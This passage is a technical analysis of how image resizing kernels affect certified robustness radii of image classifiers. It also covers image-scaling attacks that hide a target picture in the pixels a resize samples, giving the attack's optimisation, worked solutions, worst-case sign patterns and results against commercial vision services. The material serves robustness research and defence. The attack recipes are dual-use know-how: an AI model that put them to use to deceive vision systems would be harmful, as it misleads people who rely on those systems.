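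The radius in the last column shrinks because the average includes the unused values. Averaged over only the used values, it is 0.33 grey levels in all four rows, the same as on the resized image. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) reports that the total ℓ2 size of successful attacks on an OpenCV bilinear pipeline was nearly the same for raw images with sides of 672 and 1120 pixels.

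Quiring and colleagues give the squared kernel width divided by s² as an upper bound on the share of raw pixels used. For plain bilinear at s = 3 the bound is 4/9, but the true share is 1/9, because three of the four pixels under the kernel get zero weight. They describe how an attacker who controls the raw image's size can use this to downgrade the resize. If the attacker enlarges the image to an odd multiple of the network's input size, OpenCV's bilinear resizing copies single pixels. The same happens with OpenCV's bicubic and Lanczos kernels, which also have zero weight at every nonzero whole-pixel distance from their centre. Pillow is not affected because its kernels widen with s.

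### The worst-case perturbation at even s

At even s, the attacker has to move four raw pixels to move one output. The cheapest way is to give all four the same change, which in matrix form is

δ = 4Rᵀη

Each of the four raw pixels changes by the same amount as the output pixel, and the unused pixels don't change. δ is therefore four times as large as η in ℓ1, twice as large in ℓ2 and equally large in ℓ∞, which matches the radii 4r, 2r and r in the table. Apart from the pixel limits, the factor of 2 in ℓ2 is exact for every network, because changing any output pixel by a given amount takes the same ℓ2 change in the raw pixels.

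If the four raw pixels differ, adding the same amount to each may push one of them above 1 or below 0, even though their average stays within range. Lohn's attack avoids this by setting all four pixels to the desired output value, which is always within range. When s is odd, the four positions coincide, so the attack overwrites a single pixel.

Overwriting requires a larger ℓ2 change when the four pixels differ, because it also removes the differences between them. Suppose a block has the values 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the attacker wants to raise its average from 0.5 to 0.6. Adding 0.1 to each pixel is an ℓ2 change of 0.2. Setting all four to 0.6 changes them by 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, an ℓ2 change of about 0.245.

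Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so averaging four of them gives nearly the same picture as copying one. Parmar and colleagues shrank 300 face photographs with several kernels, enlarged them again and compared the results with the originals. At a factor of 64, the fixed-width kernels performed about as badly as nearest-neighbour sampling. But because 64 is even, plain bilinear averages four pixels equally, so the same certified ℓ2 radius on the output converts to a radius on the original image twice as large as with nearest-neighbour.

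### Fractional scale factors

Most photographs are not an exact multiple of the network's input size. TensorFlow's documentation contains a small example with s = 5/3. It resizes an image with five rows to three, and since the image is the 5 × 5 identity matrix, the result is the vertical resize matrix itself:

```
L  =  [ 2/3  1/3   0    0    0  ]
      [  0    0    1    0    0  ]
      [  0    0    0   1/3  2/3 ]
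```

The sampling position shifts relative to the pixels from one output row to the next. The first output row falls a third of the way between two raw rows, while the middle one falls exactly on a raw row and copies it. One copied row is enough to make ‖L‖₂ = 1.

We can predict how close any output comes to copying. Write s = p/q in lowest terms, so that output j sits at raw position

(p(2j + 1) − q) / (2q)

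If p and q are both odd, the output with 2j + 1 = q falls exactly on a pixel, and ‖R‖₂ = 1. Otherwise the numerator is always odd, so no output comes closer to a pixel than d = 1/(2q), and at least one comes exactly that close. Its weights along that axis are 1 − d and d. At s ≥ 2 no two outputs share a raw pixel, so the norm along one axis is the length of the longest row, and for a square image

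‖R‖₂ = (1 − d)² + d²

For even whole numbers, q = 1 and d = 1/2, which gives 1/2 as before. The next table applies the formula to square images resized to 224 × 224, again with r = 0.5.

| Raw side | s = p/q | ‖R‖₂ | Raw ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 2/1 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 449 | 449/224 | 0.996 | 0.50 |
| 480 | 15/7 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 125/56 | 0.982 | 0.51 |
| 560 | 5/2 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
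| 640 | 20/7 | 0.867 | 0.58 |
| 672 | 3/1 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

Enlarging the raw image from 448 × 448 to 449 × 449 halves the guaranteed radius. The norm stays well below 1 only when the raw side shares a large factor with 224, as 560 does. For a rectangular image, ‖R‖₂ is the product of the norms along the two axes. A 640 × 480 camera frame squeezed to 224 × 224 has a norm of √0.867 × 1 ≈ 0.93, so the guaranteed radius on the raw image is 0.54.

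At 449 pixels, the loss comes from a small part of the picture. The sampling position shifts by 1/224 of a pixel relative to the raw pixel grid from one output to the next, so outputs in the corners still average four raw pixels almost equally, but those at the centre almost copy one. An attacker who needs to change only the central outputs therefore needs a perturbation of about the same size on the raw image as on the resized one. If the perturbation has equal strength in every output, the raw perturbation must be about 1.57, or π/2, times as large. Along one axis, the squared raw change needed to change an output by a given amount is proportional to 1/((1 − t)² + t²), where t is the distance from the output's sampling position to the raw pixel before it. The average of this expression over t from 0 to 1 is π/2. Over two axes, the squared size therefore grows by a factor of (π/2)², and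 the size itself by π/2.

For s between 1 and 2, neighbouring outputs can share a raw pixel, so the formula for ‖R‖₂ no longer applies, but the earlier bound ‖R‖₂ ≤ 1 still holds. A system that accepts any image at least as large as its input size can therefore report r as the raw ℓ2 radius for every image. It must check the image's dimensions before reporting a larger radius.

### Other alignments of the sampling grid

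The odd-even effect depends on half-pixel centres. ONNX's specification gives the formulas for this convention and the two others in use. M is the raw side length and m is the resized one.

| Convention | Raw position of output j | ‖R‖₂ for plain bilinear downscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Half-pixel | (j + 0.5)s − 0.5 | 1 at odd s, 1/2 at even s |
| Asymmetric | js | 1 at every s |
| Aligned corners | j(M − 1)/(m − 1) | 1 at every s |

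Under the asymmetric and aligned-corner conventions, the first output pixel is a copy of the first raw pixel, so the norm is at least 1. The rows for 448 and 896 in the earlier table would then show a raw radius of 0.5 instead of 1.0.

NVIDIA's TensorRT, software for running trained networks quickly, uses the asymmetric convention by default, unlike ONNX. Someone who certifies a model with one default and deploys it with the other may claim twice the deployed system's radius. Quiring and colleagues also found the asymmetric formula in TensorFlow 1.14, so that version copies single pixels at every whole-number scale factor, even or odd.

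One of ONNX's test cases, small enough to check by hand, shrinks an image of two rows and four columns, holding the values 1 to 8, to a single row of two pixels. With half-pixel centres the result is (2.67, 4.33), and the resizing map has norm 0.745. With aligned corners the result is (1, 4), a copy of the two top corner pixels, and the norm is 1. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on the small image would become 0.67 on the original in the first case and stay at 0.5 in the second.

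In nearest-neighbour resizing, changing the grid changes which pixels are copied but not the norms. At s = 3, the half-pixel grid copies pixels 2, 5 and 8 of a nine-pixel row, and the asymmetric grid copies pixels 1, 4 and 7. PyTorch has a nearest-neighbour mode for each grid. One matches OpenCV's nearest-neighbour behaviour, which PyTorch's documentation calls buggy, and the other matches Pillow and scikit-image.

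The raw radius is r under either grid, but changing pixels 2, 5 and 8 has no effect under the asymmetric grid. Checking whether the certificate covers a particular altered image therefore requires the grid that the deployed system uses.

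## Resizing that averages every pixel: box, triangle, bicubic and Lanczos filters

Plain bilinear resizing gives a raw ℓ2 radius that jumps between r and 2r, because it uses only one or four raw pixels per output pixel, however large the raw image is. An antialiased kernel widens with the scale factor s, so it uses every raw pixel. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) describes the common method, which stretches the kernel by s, evaluates it at each raw pixel's distance from the output pixel's centre, and divides the weights by their sum. With these kernels, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius grows with the size of the raw image. Some of them have negative weights, which shrink an ℓ∞ radius.

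### The box filter

When s is a whole number, the box filter replaces each s × s block of raw pixels by its mean. Every row of R contains s² weights of 1/s², and no two blocks share a pixel, so every column contains a single weight of 1/s². The three norms follow directly:

- ‖R‖∞ = s² × 1/s² = 1
- ‖R‖₁ = 1/s²
- RRᵀ = s² × (1/s²)² × I = I/s², so ‖R‖₂ = 1/s

A certified radius r on the resized image therefore becomes r in ℓ∞, s·r in ℓ2 and s²·r in ℓ1. For an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 at 224 × 224, the box filter compares with plain bilinear (half-pixel centres) as follows:

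| Raw side | s | Raw ℓ2 radius, plain bilinear | Raw ℓ2 radius, box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 672 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 896 | 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1120 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The two give the same radius at s = 2 because both average the same four pixels. At s = 5 the box filter's radius is five times the other's.

In every row of the box column, the radius per value is 0.33 grey levels, the same as on the resized image. For the same reason, the order of conversions no longer matters when deriving an ℓ∞ radius from an ℓ2 certificate. Dividing s·r by √N gives r/√n, the same result as converting to ℓ∞ on the resized image and then carrying that limit through the resize.

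The conversion is also exact for every network if we ignore the limits on pixel values. To produce a change η on the resized image, an attacker can add each value of η to all s² pixels of its block. This raw change has the same ℓ∞ norm as η, s times its ℓ2 norm and s² times its ℓ1 norm, and no raw change that produces η has a smaller norm in any of the three. The attacker has to alter whole blocks rather than isolated pixels, so images manipulated to control an averaging filter show visible traces.

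When the scale factor s is fractional, ‖R‖₂ depends on how the library treats a pixel that straddles two blocks. If each block takes a share of the pixel in proportion to the overlap, every row sums to 1 along each axis and every column to 1/s, so ‖R‖₂ is still 1/s. Pillow's *Resample.c* instead gives a pixel full weight when its centre falls inside the window and none otherwise. Shrinking seven rows to three then averages two, three and two rows. The outputs that average only two rows determine the norm, which is 1/√2 along that axis. For a square image with s = 7/3, the raw ℓ2 radius is therefore 2r, rather than the 2.33r that proportional weighting would give.

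### The triangle filter

The antialiased bilinear kernel is a triangle. Its weight falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at a distance of s raw pixels, before normalisation. At s = 3, each output reads five pixels per axis with nonzero weight. The first two rows of the one-axis matrix are:

```
pixel        1    2    3    4    5    6    7

output 1    2/8  3/8  2/8  1/8   0    0    0
output 2     0    0   1/9  2/9  3/9  2/9  1/9
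```

Output 2 shows the normal pattern. Neighbouring windows overlap, so pixel 6 contributes 2/9 to output 2 and 1/9 to output 3. In the interior, every column sums to 1/3. Since each row sums to 1, the product bound limits the norm to at most 1/√3 per axis and 1/3 over both axes, and 1/3 is also the box filter's norm.

Output 1 differs because its window extends past the edge of the image. The library drops the missing pixel and scales the remaining weights up by 9/8, so pixel 2 gets a column sum of 3/8. The product bound over both axes rises to 3/8, but the largest singular value, computed directly, is 0.3346 instead of 0.3333. The raw ℓ2 radius is then 2.99r at s = 3. The border reduces the ℓ1 radius more, because the norm there depends on the single most influential pixel. Near a corner, that pixel has total weight (3/8)² = 9/64, so the ℓ1 radius is 7.1r, compared with 9r for the box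 filter.

Downscaling by a factor of s always shrinks a uniform brightness shift to exactly 1/s of its original size in ℓ2, so with a triangle filter, such a shift is essentially the smallest change to the original image that moves the resized image a given ℓ2 distance.

Some changes to the resized image require larger raw changes than a flat shift does. Suppose the attacker needs a checkerboard, with neighbouring resized pixels moving by ε in opposite directions. With the box filter at s = 2, the attacker can copy each pixel's change across its 2 × 2 block, which takes a raw ℓ∞ change of ε. The triangle filter at s = 2 has weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 per axis, so each output also picks up part of its neighbours' opposite change. This reduces the checkerboard to a quarter of its strength, and the attacker has to make the raw change four times as large. In ℓ2, the raw change is then eight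 times the size of the checkerboard, while a flat shift needs a raw change only twice its size. A network that is fragile only to such fine patterns could therefore have a true raw radius near 8r. But a certificate that gives only r cannot rule out fragility to smooth changes, so the guarantee remains close to 2r.

### Perturbations that survive the resize

The same mathematics applies to people who want a perturbation to survive resizing. Guo and colleagues studied photo owners who add a faint perturbation to a picture before sharing it, so that AI editing tools produce visibly wrong edits. The editor first shrinks the photo by a factor the owner does not know.

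Their lifting theorem relies on the fact that non-negative weights never enlarge an ℓ∞ perturbation. A perturbation of the full-size photo therefore cannot do more than the best perturbation of the resized photo with the same ℓ∞ limit. For the box filter at a whole-number scale factor, the owner can reach that optimum by enlarging the resized photo's best perturbation with nearest-neighbour copying. The theorem assumes an editor that responds linearly to small changes, but the bound on the resized perturbation only requires the resize to be linear.

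This recipe depends on the box filter. Shocher notes that enlarging an image and then shrinking it with an antialiased kernel generally does not return the original, but lists nearest-neighbour enlargement followed by aligned box averaging as one of the exceptions. The checkerboard shows how the recipe fails with a triangle filter.

The decay theorem of Guo and colleagues concerns perturbations that resemble random noise, with energy spread evenly over all spatial frequencies. Such a perturbation keeps only 1/s² of its energy per pixel after an ideal antialiased resize. The box filter gives the same figure, because if each raw value changes independently with standard deviation σ, the mean of s² values changes with standard deviation σ/s. The resized image also has s² times fewer values, so the perturbation's total ℓ2 size falls by a factor of s². At s = 3, random noise of total size 9 reaches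 the network at a size of about 1, while a uniform shift needs a total size of only 3 to reach it at that size.

They measured the effect on an editor by comparing the edit of a protected photo with the edit of the untouched one, using LPIPS, a learned score of how different two images look (0 for identical images). The perturbation was computed at full resolution on photos of 2 megapixels:

| Scale factor s | Change in the edit (LPIPS) | Share of the value at s = 1 | 1/s |
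|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The last two columns are calculated. Noise amplitude falls as 1/s, and the measured changes fall at about that rate or slightly faster. This agreement is only suggestive, because the theorem describes how the editor's image encoder responds, and LPIPS may not be proportional to that response.

This decay applies to random noise, but an attacker can use other perturbations. Guo and colleagues also optimised perturbations on downscaled copies of the photo, choosing at each step the scale where the perturbation had the least effect. On full-resolution photos (median 11.3 megapixels), with each value changed by at most 4/255, these perturbations still changed one editor's edits by 0.466 at s = 8. A perturbation computed at one megapixel and then enlarged reached 0.077 at the same scale. Replacing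 the default Lanczos filter with bicubic or box changed the worst-case result by only 0.001, as one would expect of smooth perturbations, which every averaging filter lets through. Good results against random noise on the raw image therefore do not justify claiming a raw ℓ2 radius above s·r.

Their editing tests used Pillow's Lanczos filter, which has negative weights, so the lifting theorem does not cover it. With that filter, changing each value in the raw photo by at most 4/255 can change a value in the resized photo by up to about 7.4/255.

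### Negative weights: the cubic kernel

Negative weights push the sum of the absolute weights above 1, and an ℓ∞ radius has to be divided by that sum. The cubic kernel has one free parameter a, which is negative in practice:

```
k(x) = (a + 2)|x|³ − (a + 3)|x|² + 1       for |x| ≤ 1
k(x) = a(|x| − 1)(|x| − 2)²                for 1 < |x| < 2
k(x) = 0                                   otherwise
```

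The second line is the negative part, one lobe on each side. The integral of (x − 1)(x − 2)² from 1 to 2 is 1/12, so the two lobes together have area a/6. The total area is 1, which means that the positive part has area 1 + |a|/6. Adding the two parts without signs gives

1 + |a|/6 + |a|/6 = 1 + |a|/3

per axis. Over two axes the absolute sum is the square of this. Pillow sets a = −0.5, which gives (7/6)² = 1.36. ONNX's default is a = −0.75, which gives 1.25² = 1.56. Suppose that bound propagation has certified the resized image to an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The raw radius is then 5.9/255 with a = −0.5 and 5.1/255 with a = −0.75.

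Carrying the 8/255 radius over unchanged to the original image is unsound for these filters, because some changes within that radius can push the resized image outside the certified ball.

The Lanczos kernel is worse. *Pushing Tensor Accelerators Beyond MatMul in a User-Schedulable Language* (2025) defines the three-lobed version as sinc(x) · sinc(x/3) for x between −3 and 3, where sinc(x) = sin(πx)/(πx). It has a negative lobe and a small positive one on each side of its central peak. The areas are 0.571 for half of the central peak, −0.089 for the next lobe and 0.017 for the outermost. Twice the sum of their absolute values, divided by the kernel's total area of 0.997, is 1.36 per axis, or 1.85 over two axes. Dividing by 1.85 reduces a radius of 8/255 on the downscaled image to 4.3/255 on the original.

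These integrals are the limit for large scale factors. At a small s the kernel is sampled at only a few points, and the exact sums differ:

| Antialiased kernel | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | Large s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic, a = −0.5 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.36 |
| Bicubic, a = −0.75 | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.56 |
| Lanczos, three lobes | 1.97 | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.85 |

The figures are ‖R‖∞ for outputs away from the image's edge. Near the edge, the Lanczos values are about 0.2% higher because the library rescales the weights of cut-off windows. Using the limit of 1.36 at s = 2 would overstate the raw radius by about 4%, so a certificate should use the actual matrix.

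### Fixed four-pixel bicubic and the worst-case pattern

Bicubic resizing without antialiasing reads four pixels per axis at every scale factor. OpenCV's source, as shown on codebrowser.dev, computes the four weights from the distance t between the sampling position and the raw pixel before it, with a = −0.75. The two outer weights are negative and add up to −|a| · t(1 − t). The absolute sum per axis is therefore

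1 + 2|a| · t(1 − t)

At odd whole-number scale factors, t = 0 and the kernel copies one pixel, so ‖R‖∞ = 1 and the radius carries over unchanged. At even factors, t = 1/2 and the absolute weights along each axis sum to 1 + |a|/2. At s = 4, ‖R‖∞ is therefore 1.25² = 1.56 for a = −0.5 and 1.375² = 1.89 for a = −0.75, which reduces the certified radius from 8/255 to 5.1/255 and 4.2/255 respectively.

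OpenCV's Lanczos kernel reads eight pixels per axis. Assuming it has the usual form, sinc(x) · sinc(x/4), the absolute values of its weights at even scale factors sum to 1.71 per axis and 2.94 over two axes, which reduces the certified radius to 2.7/255 on the original image.

An attacker reaches these limits by matching the signs of the weights. Raw pixels with positive weight go up by ε and pixels with negative weight go down by ε. For fixed bicubic at an even scale factor, the weights along each axis have the signs −, +, +, −. A pixel's weight is the product of one vertical and one horizontal weight, so the 4 × 4 window needs this pattern:

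```
 +  −  −  +
 −  +  +  −
 −  +  +  −
 +  −  −  +
```

The corner pixels go up because each one's weight is the product of two negative weights, which is positive. With a = −0.75, the four central pixels contribute 1.41ε, the eight edge pixels 0.45ε and the four corner pixels 0.04ε, for a total of 1.89ε.

At s = 4 the windows fit together without gaps or overlaps, so the attacker can repeat the pattern across the whole image and move every resized value at once. If the attacker changes each raw value of a mid-grey image by 5 grey levels in this pattern, each resized value moves by 9.5 levels, which is more than the certified 8. The attacker can also choose whether each resized value rises or falls by flipping the signs in its window.

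For the antialiased bicubic kernel, the window is 4s pixels wide. The perturbation that raises one output pixel the most increases pixel values in the central 2s × 2s square and the four corner squares, and decreases them in the four strips beside the central square. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one pattern cannot change every output by the maximum amount at the same time. The raw ℓ∞ radius must still allow for the single worst output, because a network could depend on that output alone.

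### Negative weights and ℓ2 radii

Negative weights weaken an ℓ2 certificate very little. With an antialiased bicubic kernel and a = −0.5, resizing shrinks a uniform brightness shift less than any other change, so ‖R‖₂ = 1/s away from the borders. With a = −0.75, waves with a period of six or seven output pixels shrink slightly less than a uniform shift, and at large scale factors the norm is about 3% above 1/s. The raw ℓ2 radius is close to s·r in both cases.

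This also helps when converting an ℓ2 certificate from smoothing into a raw ℓ∞ radius. If every raw value changes by at most ε, the raw change has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√N. Multiplying by ‖R‖₂ = 1/s bounds the ℓ2 change in the resized image by ε√n, the same as for the box filter. With a = −0.5, the raw ℓ∞ radius is therefore r/√n, up to the border correction. It does not need to be divided by 1.36 as well, because the ℓ2 norm takes into account that many outputs cannot all be at their worst together.

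For fixed four-pixel bicubic at s = 4 with a = −0.75, the squared weights along each axis add up to 0.72 and no two windows overlap, so ‖R‖₂ = 0.72. The raw ℓ2 radius is 1.38r, compared with 4r for the box filter and 2r for plain bilinear.

### Resizing in several steps

An image may be shrunk more than once, for instance when a website stores a reduced copy and the classifier's software reduces it again. Aligned box averaging composes exactly at whole-number factors, so two halvings equal one reduction by 4, and the product of their norms equals the norm of the single reduction. Shocher shows that the usual antialiased kernels generally do not compose. He reduced 50 image crops from 2047 to 255 pixels, either directly or in two to five steps. With standard libraries, both the resized images and the classifier's predictions depended on the sequence of steps.

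A certificate for one resizing route therefore gives no definite guarantee for another, and the norms need recomputing. Multiplying the norms of the steps gives a valid bound, but it can be loose. Two antialiased bicubic halvings with a = −0.5 each have an ℓ∞ norm of 1.41, so the product is 1.99. Multiplying the two matrices first and then summing the absolute weights gives 1.37, nearly the same as a single reduction by 4. A certified radius of 8/255 on the downscaled image becomes 4.0/255 on the original with the product of norms and 5.8/255 with the norm of the combined matrix.

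### Rounding the resized image to 8 bits

If the library stores the resized image as whole grey levels, the ℓ2 bound needs the rounding allowance of one level per value:

‖round(Rx + Rδ) − round(Rx)‖₂ ≤ ‖Rδ‖₂ + √n/255

The extra term is 1.52 for a 224 × 224 colour image. For a box filter, the guaranteed raw radius is s · (r − 1.52) if r exceeds 1.52. Otherwise, the inequality gives no guarantee.

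This loss can occur with a box filter at s = 3, where each output is the sum of nine raw values divided by nine and rounded. If the nine values add up to 904 grey levels, their mean is 100.44, which rounds to 100. Raising one of them by one level makes the sum 905 and the mean 100.56, which rounds to 101. The perturbation has the same ℓ2 size before and after resizing, so the factor of 3 is lost.

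Such blocks are common. Raising one pixel by one level flips the output upwards if the block's sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by nine, and lowering one pixel by one level flips it downwards if the remainder is 5. If a photograph's remainders are spread evenly, two in nine outputs can be flipped this way, or about 33,000 of the 150,528 values. Flipping half of them moves the resized image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, and the original image also moves by only 0.5. The attacker cannot choose the direction of each flip, so this need not change the label, but it takes the resized image to the edge of a certified ball of radius 0.5. The raw radius of 1.5 in the earlier table for a 672 × 672 image is therefore wrong for a system that rounds.

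For 8-bit raw images resized with the box filter, the certified radius r is also a sound ℓ2 radius for the raw image. To move a rounded output by m levels, the sum of its block must change by at least s²(m − 1) + 1 levels. Spreading this evenly over the s² pixels gives the smallest ℓ2 change, which is at least m levels for m ≥ 2. For m = 1, at least one raw value has to change by one level. The raw change is therefore never smaller in ℓ2 than the change in the rounded output. The larger of r and s · (r − 1.52) is also sound, and at s = 3 the second expression is larger only when r exceeds 2.28. This guarantee that r is sound does not hold for raw images with finer steps, such as 16-bit files, because a much smaller raw change can then move a rounded output by a level.

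Rounding the resized image to whole levels does not weaken the ℓ∞ bound if the raw image has 8 bits and the weights are non-negative. If raw values change by at most j levels, where j is a whole number, each average also changes by at most j levels, and rounding two numbers that differ by at most j gives whole numbers that differ by at most j. If some weights are negative, the bound on the change has to be rounded up to a whole level. For example, with antialiased bicubic at large s and a = −0.5, raw changes of at most 5 levels move a resized value by at most 6.8 levels before rounding and at most 7 after.

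A change that leaves the resized image identical before rounding also leaves it identical after rounding. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that whether such changes fit in an 8-bit image depends on the filter and the scale factor. For bicubic halving, the pattern of 1, −3, 3 and −1 steps is the smallest possible away from the border. For Lanczos halving, they prove that any such pattern away from the border needs an entry of at least 63,150, while an 8-bit image allows at most 255. At s = 1.5, the bound exceeds 5 billion for bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos.

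They also tried computing an invisible change with ordinary fractions and rounding it to whole levels, which is easier. None of the 72 candidates produced identical resized images, and about 1% of the output values differed. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing 1% of the values by one level gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.15, so the resized image can still lie well inside a certified ball. One can check this by resizing both images and measuring the distance between them.

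That check has to use the deployed library. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) compared resizing tools on a synthetic 6 × 6 image and found clear differences between tools that nominally used the same method, which it attributes partly to different rounding in Pillow and OpenCV. A library that also rounds the intermediate image, between the horizontal and vertical passes, adds another error of up to one level per value when the weights are non-negative, and the general ℓ2 allowance doubles to 3.04. Certifying the unrounded result keeps the factor s.

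## Scaling attacks: hiding one image inside another

A scaling attack stores a second picture in the raw pixels that the kernel copies. Nearest-neighbour resizing at s = 4 copies one pixel in sixteen. People who look at the raw image see the original picture, while the network receives only the second.

The idea first appeared in a preprint, *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017). The team made two sheep pictures of 224 × 672 pixels and gave them to a sample program that comes with Caffe, a deep learning framework. The program shrank each picture to 224 × 224 with its default bilinear resizing, and a GoogleNet classifier labelled the results "white wolf" and "lynx cat". The preprint explains the effect with nearest-neighbour resizing from 4 × 4 pixels to 2 × 2, which copies a quarter of the pixels. The attacker puts the hidden picture in those pixels and a decoy in the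 rest. The team was still working on software to combine the two pictures, and Xiao and colleagues (2019) later automated that step by treating it as an optimisation problem.

### The smallest change that produces a chosen target

Let x be the raw image that people should see (the source) and t the small picture that the network should receive (the target). The attacker solves

```
minimise    ‖δ‖₂
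subject to  ‖R(x + δ) − t‖∞ ≤ ε
            0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1
```

The first constraint makes the resized image match the target to within ε per value, and the second keeps the raw image valid. Xiao and colleagues used ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. They also describe a weaker version in which the attacker chooses only the target. The raw image may then not look like anything recognizable, which makes it easy to notice.

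The attacker needs only R, which means knowing the kernel and the size of the resized image. The problem doesn't involve the network or its training data.

If we set ε to 0 and ignore the pixel limits, the solution is

δ = Rᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹(t − Rx)

For nearest-neighbour resizing, RRᵀ is the identity, so the attack is the earlier recipe δ = Rᵀη with η = t − Rx. Suppose a row of nine pixels runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, which resizes to (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), and the target is (0.9, 0.1, 0.6). The attacker raises pixel 2 by 0.7, lowers pixel 5 by 0.4 and lowers pixel 8 by 0.2, an ℓ2 change of 0.83. A box filter also resizes this row to (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), but the smallest change that reaches the same target shifts all three pixels in each block by that block's amount. Its ℓ2 norm is √3 times as large, 1.44.

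Solving the full problem at once takes a lot of computation, because a 672 × 672 image has 451,584 unknowns per colour channel. Libraries resize horizontally and then vertically, so Xiao and colleagues work backwards. They first find a 224-pixel-wide image that shrinks vertically to the target, solving for one column at a time. They then find a full-width image that shrinks horizontally to that one, solving for one row at a time. Each column or row is a separate problem with at most 672 unknowns. This loses a little precision in general, but with ε = 0 and no pixel limits the two steps give exactly the δ above.

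They also tested commercial image recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which do not disclose how they resize images. There are few plausible settings (100 input sizes and six kernels), and 150 specially made images were enough to identify the one each service used. They then hid the same image of a sheep in 935 photographs of 800 × 600 pixels, none of which showed sheep or similar animals. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most confident label for every image. Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

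These figures measure whether the services received the sheep, not whether a person would have noticed it. Scale factors of about 2.7 and 3.6 leave the attacker relatively few unused pixels.

### How many pixels the attacker has to change

Quiring and colleagues traced the attack to two quantities, the scale factor s and the kernel width w. Their bound of w²/s² on the share of raw pixels used holds because each output uses at most w² pixels, and there is one output for every s² raw pixels. When the result exceeds 1, kernels overlap and some raw pixels count more than once. The table gives the bound for the fixed-width kernels in OpenCV, capped at 100%:

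| Kernel | Width | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 25% | 6.25% | 4% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 100% | 25% | 16% | 4% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 16% |
| Lanczos | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |

The attacker often controls the scale factor s, because the system accepts images of any size. If the kernel width w is fixed, doubling the raw image's side length cuts the share of raw pixels that affect the output to a quarter. With Pillow's antialiased kernels, w grows with s, so the attacker gains nothing by submitting a larger image. The bound for Pillow's bilinear kernel is 4 at every scale factor, which means each raw pixel contributes to about four outputs.

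In signal processing, this weakness is called aliasing. Sampling a row every s pixels can only represent patterns that repeat every 2s pixels or more slowly. If a resize samples without averaging first, finer patterns turn into coarser ones that were not in the original. The same effect makes a wheel seem to turn backwards on film. In a scaling attack, the raw image contains isolated dots s pixels apart, a pattern too fine for the small image to represent. The resize samples at the same spacing, so it picks up every dot, and the dots form a complete picture. Quiring and colleagues therefore call the attack targeted aliasing. Averaging over a window at least s pixels wide, as an antialiased kernel does, mixes each dot with its neighbours before sampling.

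The bound depends on how many pixels a kernel uses but not on their weights, so it can make a kernel look safer than it is. At s = 4, fixed-width bicubic resizing uses every raw pixel, but the four central pixels in each window have most of the weight, so an attacker can concentrate the change there.

### What people noticed

A successful attack has to satisfy two conditions. The network must recognise the target, and people must not. Quiring and colleagues tested them separately.

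They used VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier, and paired each of 600 source images with a random target from a different class. The sources fell into five ranges of scale factor (2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 7.5 and 7.5 to 10), with 120 images in each. For the first condition, they checked whether VGG19's five most likely labels for the resized attack image and for the target shared at least one label. When the solver found no solution, they relaxed the tolerance step by step from 1 to 50.

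VGG19 recognised the target in every attack on nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, except those on Pillow's bilinear kernel. For that kernel, the solver could not find a solution for some pairs, and the success rate was 87%.

To test the second condition, 36 people looked at attack images and chose one or more classes they could see from three options: the source's, the target's and an unrelated one. The attack counted as hidden if a person chose only the source's class. With the OpenCV and TensorFlow kernels, most attack images went unnoticed once the scale factor exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic kernels, participants always spotted the target at the scale factors tested. Pillow's nearest-neighbour kernel gives no such protection because it copies single pixels, as other libraries' nearest-neighbour kernels do.

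The team also measured visibility with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If e is the root-mean-square change per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(1/e)

in decibels (dB), so a higher figure means a smaller change. Quiring and colleagues treat values above 25 dB as a strong match between two images and values below 15 dB as a failed attack. These limits correspond to e of about 14 and 45 grey levels.

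For nearest-neighbour resizing, we can predict the PSNR from the scale factor s and the root-mean-square difference per value, d, between the target and the resized source. The attacker changes one in every s² raw pixels by this amount, so the root-mean-square change over the raw image is e = d/s and the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(s/d). With d = 0.3, this gives 16.5 dB at s = 2, 24.4 dB at s = 5 and 30.5 dB at s = 10. The PSNR reaches 25 dB at s ≈ 5.3, close to the scale factor at which the participants stopped noticing most attacks.

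The smallest raw change that replaces a 224 × 224 colour image depends strongly on the kernel. The next table gives this change for each kernel at s = 4 and d = 0.3, using the closed formula for δ. The pixel limits can only increase these figures.

| Kernel | Raw ℓ2 change | Change per value, in grey levels | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 116 | 19 | 22.5 dB |
| Fixed-width bicubic (a = −0.75) | 161 | 26 | 19.7 dB |
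| Plain bilinear | 233 | 38 | 16.5 dB |
| Box | 466 | 77 | 10.5 dB |

Fixed-width bicubic resizing is easier to attack here than plain bilinear resizing, even though it uses four times as many pixels, because its central weights are about 0.35 each, compared with 0.25 for each of the four bilinear weights.

### Attacks designed for averaging kernels

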